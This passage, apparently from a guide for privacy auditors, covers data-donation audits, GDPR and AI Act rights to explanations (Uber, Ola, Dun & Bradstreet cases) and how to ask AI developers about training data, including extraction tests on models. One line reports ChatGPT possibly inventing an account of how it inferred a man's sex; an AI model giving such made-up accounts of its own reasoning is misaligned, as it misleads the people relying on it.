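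*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) is a study of recommendations based on the watch histories of 347 TikTok users. The researchers put each person's videos in order and labelled a video "exploitation" if it resembled videos the person had already engaged with, and "exploration" if it did not. They compared the results with those of automated accounts and with randomised data, because popular topics recur by chance. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos appeared to exploit a known interest.

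The researchers inferred the labels themselves, because TikTok's package does not include the reasons for showing a video. The comparisons make chance a less likely explanation, but they cannot show what caused any single recommendation.

NORC's *Online Sports Betting Hits Social Feeds* (2026), a more recent audit, recruited participants from AmeriSpeak, NORC's panel designed to represent the American population. They donated data from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the researchers looked for content about sports betting, casinos and prediction markets in what each person had seen during the week before donating. About 10% of users saw roughly half of all the gambling content, according to *Data Donation*, NORC's summary of its work.

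That concentration matters to a regulator deciding whether to protect everyone slightly or a few people more, and an average would have hidden it. But exposure is probably more evenly spread over a year than over one week, because someone who saw nothing that week may have seen a great deal the next. Like most data packages, these do not show whether the person went looking for the content.

NORC gives a margin of sampling error of 3.8 percentage points for its August 2024 survey and 2.9 points for the combined surveys of December 2025 and January 2026. Those margins cover chance in selecting the people surveyed, but not the possibility that heavy gamblers were especially reluctant to donate their data, which would make the total look too small and could change how concentrated it appears.

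NORC has also used donated data to compare groups, and found that Black, Latino, lower-income and rural respondents saw disproportionately more food and drink advertising. The ratios between groups can be accurate even in a biased sample if the bias is similar in every group. For example, if donors in each group saw 20% more advertising than non-donors, every group's figure would be too high but the ratios would be right. The comparison would be misleading if heavy users were more likely to donate in one group than in another, so the auditor should compare donors with non-donors within each group as well as overall.

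## Obtaining an explanation of an automated decision

Pooled data can show that a system treats people differently in pay or rejections, but it seldom shows why. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to some of the reasoning behind certain automated decisions. A company must tell the person that it makes such decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain what the processing means for her and what consequences to expect. Most of what AI systems do falls outside this right, so an auditor should first check that the decision qualifies.

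### Which decisions count

Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions covered by Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

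Companies cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The employee needs both the training and the authority to depart from the recommendation. According to a common view, though, a genuine check of each case did take the decision outside Article 22, even if the employee was inclined to trust the software.

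Companies could also split the work of making a decision. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank might not know how the score worked. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, continue or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. A participant refused by a bank should therefore write to both the bank and the agency that scored her.

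### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought the best-known cases on this right. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had won a landmark case in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021, led a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver in three actions in Amsterdam, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, supported them.

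The drivers wanted to know how software managed their work. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, drivers in the first Uber case asked for their personal data and for information on "batched matching" (which pairs drivers with passengers), "upfront pricing" and how Uber calculated their average ratings. Drivers in the Ola case asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated trips, according to WageIndicator.

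The second Uber case concerned drivers who had lost their accounts. Uber had sent them a notice saying they had broken its terms by committing fraud. WageIndicator notes that there was no personal contact and that the drivers lost significant income. A driver cannot rebut an accusation of fraud without knowing which trips or actions it concerns.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on all three cases in March 2021. It ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. A month later, in a short decision in another case, the court found that Uber had dismissed drivers by solely automated means. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber had one week to restore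 their accounts.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three original cases on 4 April 2023, largely in the drivers' favour. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court required both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Turki also covers a warning in a trade-union study that pending changes to the GDPR would make such results harder to obtain.

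Four drivers in the deactivation case argued that no human had meaningfully considered their dismissal. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown otherwise. Turki reports that Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. So a company that relies on human review has to show what the reviewer knew and had the authority to change. Auditors should ask about both, and whether anyone contacted the person before the decision.

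Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023, more than two and a half years after the first rulings, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The dispute concerned the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the penalty but no later disclosure. The litigation is therefore good evidence that courts will order explanations and punish delay, but much weaker evidence that the drivers ever received a usable explanation.

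### What the drivers learned from pooled records

Drivers learned more about their pay from pooled records, which did not require an explanation from Uber. Worker Info Exchange worked with Oxford researchers on the study by Binns and colleagues, which covers trips from 2016 to 2024, according to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation.

Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, which reduces the driver's share of a £20 fare from £15 to £14.20, a loss of just over 5%. On some trips the company took more than half the fare. University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) adds that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. The study also found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which adjusts fares and pay by algorithm, drivers spent more time waiting for jobs and their work became harder to predict.

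Uber rejected the findings (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). The commission figures are difficult to dispute for these drivers because they come from Uber's own records. The participants were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for all British drivers.

The records also don't show why Uber's share rose on expensive trips. Uber might have set a rule to keep more of those fares, or its software might have detected that drivers accept such trips anyway, and only Uber can say which. But a driver who has seen the change in the pooled data can ask a much more precise question, such as how the system set his pay for a particular trip on which Uber kept 52% of the fare. Uber would have to answer if a court agreed that the pay decision significantly affects him and that no human took part in it.

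### What an explanation must contain

The leading judgment on explanations concerns a phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her showed very good credit.

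In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency supplied nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that it had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list was close to what an auditor would want:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
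- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data produced the same value
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The agency must give a concise and intelligible explanation even if its system is complex, and CK must be able to tell from it which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

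For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, since people cannot contest a decision they don't understand.

The words "actually applied" are the most useful in the ruling for auditors, because a general account of how scoring usually works does not satisfy them. If the agency had really produced one profile for CK and another for the phone company, she could ask for the second profile and an explanation of the difference.

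The court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK gained no general right to see other people's scores. Her right to a copy of her data lets her check whether the agency's data about her is correct, but she has no comparable way to check on her own whether the agency has described its method truthfully.

### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose a phone company accepts customers whose credit score is at least 60. An applicant scores 52 and asks the credit agency why. The agency's software starts everyone at 15 points and adds points for three facts:

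| Fact | Points available | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past three years | None: 30; one: 12; more: 0 | One | 12 |
| Time at current address | Two years or more: 10; less: 5 | One year | 5 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | None or one: 20; more: 5 | One | 20 |

Her score is 15 + 12 + 5 + 20 = 52. The agency could reply in several ways. It might write:

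> Our system automatically evaluates several factors relevant to creditworthiness and gives them appropriate weight.

This is useless. It would be equally true of an applicant who scored 75, and it does not tell her which facts the agency used. The agency could instead send the formula, in which each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is not:

> S = 15 + 30[m = 0] + 12[m = 1] + 5[t < 24] + 10[t ≥ 24] + 20[a ≤ 1] + 5[a > 1]

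The formula is complete and exact. A specialist who knew what the letters stood for could recalculate the score, but most applicants could not, and under the CJEU's ruling the agency has not met its duty by sending it. An adequate answer might read:

> Your score was 52, and the phone company requires 60. We used three facts about you: one missed payment, in March of last year; one year at your current address; and one credit application in the past six months. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 70 and passed. If you had lived at your address for two years, you would have scored 57, which is still too low.

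This explanation is longer than the formula and contains less information, because it leaves out most of the points table, but the applicant can act on it. If she never missed a payment, she knows which entry to correct and can show that the correction would reverse the decision.

An auditor can also use the explanation to test the agency. Another participant with one missed payment, a year at her address and one credit application should also score 52. If she scores 44, the agency has left a factor out of its explanation, has the wrong data about one of the two women, or changed its method between the two scores. The auditor can check the copies of their data for errors and ask the agency whether its method changed. If neither wrong data nor a change of method accounts for the gap, the explanation is probably incomplete. With a few hundred participants, the auditor could check whether the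 unexplained gaps correlate with sex, age or postcode.

Systems with hundreds of inputs are harder to test this way. Many different changes might have reversed the decision, and a company can choose to mention the most innocent one. Participants should therefore ask which facts counted most against them, and also what would have changed the result.

### When a company claims a trade secret

The CJEU also ruled that the data protection authority or the court decides whether a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to that authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and can order disclosure of all, some or none of the protected details. An Austrian law that excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the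 GDPR.

The ruling weakens companies' position because they can no longer refuse an explanation just by declaring something secret. But it strengthens their position too, because the court balanced explanations against other people's rights. The EDPB had read the GDPR's protection of those rights as limiting only the copy of the data. The ruling is also more flexible than that of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which, in Eurofound's summary, held that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. The Amsterdam judgment therefore doesn't settle the matter for auditors.

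When a company refuses on this ground, the participant can ask it in writing to submit the material to the authority. She may never see the material, but someone independent of the company will have examined it. She should also point out that she is asking for reasons, not source code. In the example above, the agency could explain the refusal fully without publishing its points table.

### Chatbots, hiring tools and suspended accounts

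A chatbot's reply is seldom a decision under Article 22. Bad advice about a user's tenancy may harm her, but she decides what to do with it, so Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle her to know why the model wrote it. That right can arise when a company uses the same model to decide something about her. The table applies the rulings to some typical cases. Its answers are predictions, because the rulings concern credit scores and drivers' accounts.

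| Situation | Does she have a right to an explanation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot advises a user not to apply for a loan | No | She remains free to apply |
| A language model scores job applications, and software rejects everyone below a cut-off | Yes | The GDPR names recruitment without human intervention as an example |
| A model ranks 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 | Probably, for the other 480 | No human considered their applications |
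| A loan officer reads a model's summary and then the whole file, and decides | Probably not | The officer has the information and the authority to disagree |
| Software suspends the account of someone who uses a chatbot for recipes | Probably not | The effect is small, and she can use another service |
| Software suspends an account on which a freelancer's income depends | Arguably | The deactivated Uber drivers also lost their income |

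The company that uses the model will usually have to answer, even if it knows little about how the model works. Asking the model why it rejected the applicant and forwarding the reply would not meet the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". The reply would be newly generated text, which may sound convincing but have little to do with what produced the score.

An employer could give a better explanation by running the application again with one fact changed. If the model scores an application at 48, but at around 71 each time the employer removes a two-year gap in employment, that is reasonable evidence that the gap counted heavily. The employer should run both versions several times, because a language model can give different scores to the same text.

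A participant who has received such a decision can add these questions to her access request:

> On 4 May you rejected my application. Please tell me (1) whether software made this decision or produced a score or recommendation for it, and which company supplied the software; (2) which of my personal data it used, and which facts counted most against me; (3) what difference in my data would have changed the result; and (4) whether a person reviewed the decision before you sent it, what information they had, and whether they could have changed it. Please also include any score or profile in the copy of my data.

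If the company answers the last question by saying that nobody reviewed the decision, it concedes that Article 22 applies. If it says that somebody did, it may later have to prove that specific claim, as Uber had to.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) may not apply if a company can show genuine human review, even if software heavily influenced the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers more of these cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

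Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, so it also covers decisions in which a person took part. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it should cover any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the result. The systems covered include those used for hiring, managing workers, checking creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and pricing health and life insurance. They do not include general chatbots or software that suspends chatbot users' accounts. The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

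The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is formally in force, because the general application date of 2 August 2026 applies to it under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI in July 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and education. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

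It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The right applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. The European Union also amended Article 111(2), so that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt an employer that keeps using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A company could cite either the postponement or the amendment to refuse an explanation.

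BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU already requires this under the GDPR, which has no comparable exemption for older systems. Participants should therefore base their requests on Article 15(1)(h) and also cite Article 86, especially if they expect the company to say that a human made the decision.

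## Asking an AI developer what personal data it trained on

People can ask an AI developer what personal data about them it trained on, because training on personal data is a form of processing. Unlike a credit agency, which can open an applicant's file to explain a refusal, the developer has no file on most of the people in its training data, because it collected their names and stories along with billions of words about everything else. The answer depends on whether a person asks about text scraped from the web, data from their own accounts, or the trained model.

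| Target | What the developer stores | Can it search by person? | What an answer could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped data | Text and images from web pages, sometimes with the page's address and the date | Only by something in the text, such as an email address, or by the page's address | That a particular page about her was in the dataset, but rarely that nothing about her was |
| Account data | Conversations and settings filed under the account, and perhaps a training copy without the account number | Yes for the original, not always for the copy | Which conversations the developer chose for training |
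| Trained model | Numbers that training has adjusted | No. The developer can only prompt the model and read what it produces | That the model reproduces particular facts about her |

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, recommends that developers tell requesters whether they have read a request as being about the training data or the model. A requester is safer naming the training data, the model and her chat history herself, because a developer asked only "What data do you have about me?" can send her chat history and treat the request as answered.

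### How OpenAI answered a request for training data

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one such request. On 17 June 2023 a person whose name the Commission has removed asked OpenAI for:

- the categories of personal data it had processed about them
- a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model, and its legal ground for doing so
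- the names of the third parties with which it had shared their data
- the names of the third parties from which it had obtained their data
- whether it thought any of its processing fell under Article 22, on automated decisions

The reply did not satisfy the requester, who complained to the Dutch data protection authority that October. The case passed to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which wrote to OpenAI in September 2024. On 16 October, OpenAI sent the requester a copy of the data it held and told them which categories of data it had processed and who it had shared them with. It also explained how it trained its models, how long it kept data, and that it used information publicly available on the internet. The requester replied the next day that their data was still not easily accessible, and objected to OpenAI training on it.

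In its next letter, dated 4 November 2024, OpenAI said its training data was unstructured, that it did not link the contents to particular identities, and that it had no index like a search engine's for finding what related to one person. It said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything the data included about the person. It said it had found no instance of the complainant's verified email address. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

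The Commission then noted that OpenAI had provided the requested data. It asked the complainant to object if they disagreed, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. It signed the record on 9 May 2025.

No authority therefore ruled on whether searching for one email address is an adequate answer. The Commission's view that OpenAI had provided the data is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statement that its search could not find all of it. A developer could cite the case as a sign that a regulator tolerated this kind of search, but the case is a poor precedent because it rests on the complainant's silence. The Commission's summary does not mention a list of the third parties that had supplied data or an answer about Article 22, though OpenAI's letters may have included both.

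OpenAI's technical explanation is plausible, since CNIL accepts that a very large text dataset is hard to search by keyword. But a developer that can search for an email address can presumably search for any other exact string, such as a username, a phone number or a sentence from a blog. The complainant might have learned more by supplying several such strings.

### The Polish and Austrian complaints

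In 2023, Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography and got one that gave the wrong title and date for a paper he had co-written. On 27 March he emailed OpenAI to ask for a correction and for all the information it had about him, including "the external data that you used". His lawyer, Gawronski, described the correspondence to the Polish authority in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023).

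OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had generally blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. In April it told him it could not correct the sentence, and sent a link to its privacy policy and a PDF headed as a response to an access request. When he asked again about categories, sources and recipients, it sent links to web pages about its subcontractors, then general information about how its models worked and where their data came from. He complained on 29 August 2023.

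Blocking a name may help someone a chatbot has defamed, but it does not reveal what data the answers were based on. It also makes an audit harder, because it removes outputs they could have used as evidence.

The Polish authority confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI (Silicon UK, *Poland Probes OpenAI Over Data Protection Worries*). On 20 May 2025 its president said a decision would come within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). There was no sign of a published decision in early December 2026, though one may exist.

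noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024 about inaccurate data in ChatGPT and the impossibility of getting access to it. According to the case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent the complainant a reply to the access request that June, which noyb thought incomplete. The case then went to Ireland too. The log's last entry, of 20 January 2025, records its transfer to a complaint-handling unit, and noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025.

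### What other developers have replied

Melodi Dincer, a technology law researcher at UCLA, and colleagues at three American universities sent requests to seven developers under California's access law. They asked each company for all of the requester's data that it had used to develop, train or improve a generative model. They reported the results to the state's privacy agency in August 2024.

| Developer | Reply |
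|---|---|
| Amazon | Directed the requester to her account data and the privacy policy |
| Anthropic | Acknowledged the request and said it might verify her identity |
| Google | Confirmed that it had received the form |
| Inflection AI | Told her to type her name and an export command to its chatbot |
| Meta | Could not process the request, and asked for examples or screenshots of its models' outputs that contained her data |
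| Microsoft | Sent two files of data from her account |
| OpenAI | Sent automatic instructions for exporting chats, deleting an account and correcting data |

Six of the seven developers disclosed no training data. Four (Amazon, Inflection AI, Microsoft and OpenAI) responded as if the request were about a user account. The files Microsoft sent contained empty latitude and longitude columns and what looked like the requester's search history. A machine learning researcher who examined the files could not tell whether Microsoft had trained anything on them.

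These results are weaker evidence of lawbreaking than they look, because it was unclear whether California's law covered training data. Dincer and colleagues wrote to the agency partly to ask whether it did. The replies are also more than two years old, and some developers have since explained their approach publicly.

Anthropic, for instance, says on its web page about training data requests that it does not link personal data it collects incidentally to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find someone's data. It invites people who are worried about an answer from its chatbot, Claude, to send their name and email address, the prompt, a screenshot or details of the answer, and any web addresses the answer referred to.

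CNIL supports part of this, saying that a developer may ask the requester for prompts that she believes reveal her data in the model. But a screenshot is little help with a question about scraped data, since a model may never repeat most of the data it was trained on. If Meta's 2024 reply were the rule, people could ask about their data only after the model had leaked it.

### What it means when a search finds nothing

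Suppose the woman in Dublin appears in 20 documents in a developer's training data, such as race results and old forum posts. Suppose also that each document independently has a 2% chance of containing her email address. Both figures are illustrative. The chance that none of the 20 contains the address is

0.98²⁰ = 0.668

so the chance that a search for it finds anything is

1 − 0.668 = 0.332, or about 33%

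A competent and honest search will miss her about two times in three, even though she is in the data 20 times. In general, if she appears in *n* documents and each contains the identifier with probability *p*, the chance of finding her is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that a document contains the address | In 5 documents | In 20 documents | In 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
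| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

A negative answer should therefore change an auditor's estimate only slightly. Suppose she thought the woman was equally likely to appear in 20 documents or in none. After the search, the chance that the woman appears in 20 falls from 50% to 0.668 ÷ (0.668 + 1), or 40%.

Even a positive answer will usually leave out about 19 of the 20 documents, because the search finds only those that contain the address. Each document has a 2% chance of containing it, so the average is 0.4 documents out of 20 (20 × 0.02), or 1.2 when at least one contains it.

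The calculation overstates the chance of finding her if the documents are copies of each other. Twenty copies of the same page will either all contain the address or all lack it, so the chance falls back to 2%.

Privacy filters make a person's data even harder to find. The EDPB recommends that developers filter out text formatted like an identifier, such as a phone number. A filter that removed nine in ten email addresses would cut *p* from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of finding the woman in Dublin from 33% to 4%. So the more thoroughly a developer removes identifiers, the more often it can truthfully say that it found nothing, even though the race results still name her.

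The same weakness affects OpenAI's promise to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training. If the filter removes only documents that contain the email address, it will remove fewer than one document in 20 on average.

Searching for a name finds more documents, but many will be about other people, and the developer can't send one Mary Murphy the personal data of the others. Searching for a rare username, a distinctive sentence, or a name combined with an employer or village avoids this problem. The requester should supply several such strings and ask which ones the developer searched for.

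### Searching by web address

If someone knows which pages mention her, she can ask about those pages. In one of CNIL's examples, a developer whose text dataset is too large to search easily by keyword asks the requester for the addresses of the pages that mention her. The developer then looks them up in an index of the addresses it scraped, like the index for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers have used. CNIL stresses that the GDPR does not require developers to build such an index or to keep every address.

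The EDPB has gone further in a draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It recommends that developers map and inventory the data they scrape, record when they collected it, and validate it before training. Developers that cannot notify each person individually must at least publish a privacy notice. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the notice may need to include:

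- a list of sources that is as complete as possible
- whether the sources are publicly accessible
- the characteristics of the crawler, the program that collects the pages

As good practice, developers may also have to publish the domain names and page addresses in searchable form, the collection dates and, for data they bought, contact details for the company that collected it. This would let anyone look up a page without sending a request.

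These guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026). For now, an auditor can cite the draft to show what regulators consider feasible, but not as an established duty.

Some crawlers follow links from page to page without a fixed limit. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the EDPB's draft acknowledges that developers therefore cannot know what they have collected, but still imposes obligations that assume they do. That is a fair criticism of rules that require a developer to know whose data it has. It is much less convincing as an objection to asking for a list of page addresses, because a crawler has to know a page's address to fetch it.

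A dataset of identified people is far easier to search. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a company refines a model with posts from a closed group of 5,000 people. The data is recent and includes full names, email addresses and participant numbers, so the EDPB would expect the company to inform each person individually. The company could hardly claim that it had no way to find one of them in the data. An auditor studying a specialised model should therefore ask about the smaller datasets used to refine it as well as the web-scale ones.

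A request covering all this might read:

> Please answer separately for data you scraped or bought, data from my account, and your trained models.
>
> 1. Did you collect any of the web pages listed below? For each one you collected, please tell me the date and whether its text remained in any dataset you used for training.
> 2. Please search your training datasets for exact matches to my two email addresses, my username, and the sentence from my blog quoted below, and tell me which datasets you searched and which you did not.
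> 3. Did you remove email addresses or usernames from the text before that search?
> 4. If you cannot trace where my data came from, please name all the sources of the datasets that may contain it.
> 5. Did you prompt your models to check whether they reproduce data about me? If so, please send me the prompts and outputs.

Question 3 is included because of the filter problem. If the developer answers yes, the requester knows why its search found nothing and that she should rely on the page addresses. She may worry about giving the developer more of her details, but CNIL says the developer may use them only to handle her request.

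### Data from the requester's own account

Account data should be the easiest of the three to ask about. OpenAI promised not to train on content from the complainant's account, which suggests that it can identify that account's conversations when it selects training data. If so, it should also be able to say which of them it selected before the promise.

A developer that has removed the account numbers from its training copies could still have a record of which conversations it selected. The requester should ask for that record and ask whether the developer had already used the conversations when she opted out. An opt-out generally protects only against later training because, in the EDPB's words, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model".

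The range of account data is also widening, because people now connect AI agents to their email and messages. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several companies, which the Commission did not name, had planned to train models on data that their agents extracted from private messages. The Commission considers this a breach of the GDPR and obtained commitments that it would not happen.

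Access requests are one way to test such commitments. Someone who has connected an agent to her mailbox can ask what the agent copied, how long the company will keep it and whether the company has used any of it for training. An admission would be important evidence, but she could not check a denial.

Someone who emailed her is in a worse position, because he may have no account with the company and not know that an agent read his message. He can also send a request, but he needs to know which company to ask. An auditor can help by pairing participants. One connects an agent, and the other later asks the company about the messages he sent, with the first participant's knowledge.

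### Whether the model itself contains personal data

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No single weight is a record about a particular person, and regulators and lawyers disagree about whether the weights can be personal data. If they can, the right of access covers the model as well as its training data.

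Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 paper that language models contain no personal data, and Denmark's had taken the same view in 2023. Nolte, Finck and Meding explain in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that, on this view, training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities, so the model no longer contains the original data. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregate conclusions.

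Nolte and colleagues reject this for three reasons. First, the format of information does not matter under the GDPR. A JPEG photo of someone's face can be personal data even though nobody can read the face in the file's raw contents. Second, language models reproduce some of their training text word for word, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10%. Third, a model contains a person's data if someone can retrieve it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the rights to access, correct and erase personal data extend to such models.

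Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for an opinion on the question in September 2024 so that authorities across Europe would follow the same approach, according to UODO's *Oświadczenie irlandzkiego organu ochrony danych w sprawie Meta AI*, a Polish version of an Irish statement. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion to mean that a model is anonymous only if nobody can extract personal data from it by reasonable means and its outputs do not relate to the people in its training data. They expect most models to fail that test.

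CNIL nearly agrees about large language models trained on public sources, saying that these models can generally provide information about people, especially public figures. The test may still develop. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, reports in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the EDPB adopted guidelines on anonymous data in July 2026 that take account of a recent CJEU judgment.

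The Hamburg authority's argument from the nature of the weights is the weaker one, because by the same reasoning a compressed photograph would be anonymous. Whether a model has memorised any of its training data is a question of fact, and researchers have shown that some models have. But this doesn't mean that a model contains data about everyone in its training set. A model that can output a politician's date of birth may have kept nothing from a running club's results page. The useful question for an access request is whether the model can produce the requester's data.

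Developers cannot reliably tell what personal data a model was trained on by examining its weights. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, argued that researchers could make some associations inside a model visible, but not in a way that showed which personal data it had memorised. Nolte and colleagues illustrated how scattered a fact can be within a model by editing GPT-J, a small model, to change the last name it gave for the US president. The edited model gave the new name in response to the targeted prompt, but still gave the old one in response to a related prompt.

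CNIL therefore recommends that developers prompt the model, using a prepared list of questions and whatever the requester has told them. What they should then reply depends on what they find:

| What the developer finds | What CNIL recommends it tell her |
|---|---|
| The model reproduces her data | Confirm this, and send examples of the outputs |
| Her data is in the training dataset, but it has not tested whether the model kept it | Confirm that it trained on her data and that the model may have stored it |
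| It can neither find her data in the model nor rule it out | Say that the model may have memorised data about her |

Most people can expect the answer in the bottom row, which is honest but gives an auditor almost nothing to check. The legal dispute about weights therefore matters less for access requests than for the right to erasure, where its outcome could determine whether a developer has to retrain or filter a model.

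### Checking the answer from outside

An auditor who doubts a developer's reply could test the model herself. She could try to extract training text from it, run a membership test to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data, or publish unique strings and later check whether the model was trained on them.

**Extraction** means prompting a model until it reproduces text from its training data. Dincer and colleagues cite researchers who obtained names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, and others who got similar results from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Studies reviewed by Nolte and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, that models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in the training data, and that they are more likely to reproduce it when prompted with a longer extract from the original. So the auditor should give the model the exact opening of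 a page about the participant and check whether it continues the text correctly.

If a model reproduces a long and obscure passage from a web page exactly, that is strong evidence that it trained on the page or a copy. The person testing it must first switch off web search and any connected documents, because CNIL warns that people can mistake what a chatbot has just looked up for what the model has memorised.

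Correct facts are weaker evidence than exact text, because a model can guess them. ChatGPT told Łukasz Olejnik that he was male and, when he asked how it knew, described analysing photographs and biographical sources. His complaint relies on that description. Neither answer shows what OpenAI held about him, because ChatGPT could have guessed his sex from his first name and could have made up the description. A phone number would be a better test, because a model has a one in a million chance of guessing six random digits.

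Failing to extract personal data from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. If each of 20 documents had a 0.1% chance of being memorised, the chance that the model memorised at least one would be about 2%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 88%. Published estimates of the per-document chance span that whole range, and the auditor would still need to find a prompt that extracts the memorised text.

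This evidence mostly concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Later models are often larger, but developers also work to prevent such leaks, and Anthropic says it uses techniques to make them less likely. Old success rates may therefore not apply, so an auditor should first try her prompts on well-known text that was almost certainly in the model's training data and on text written after that data ends.

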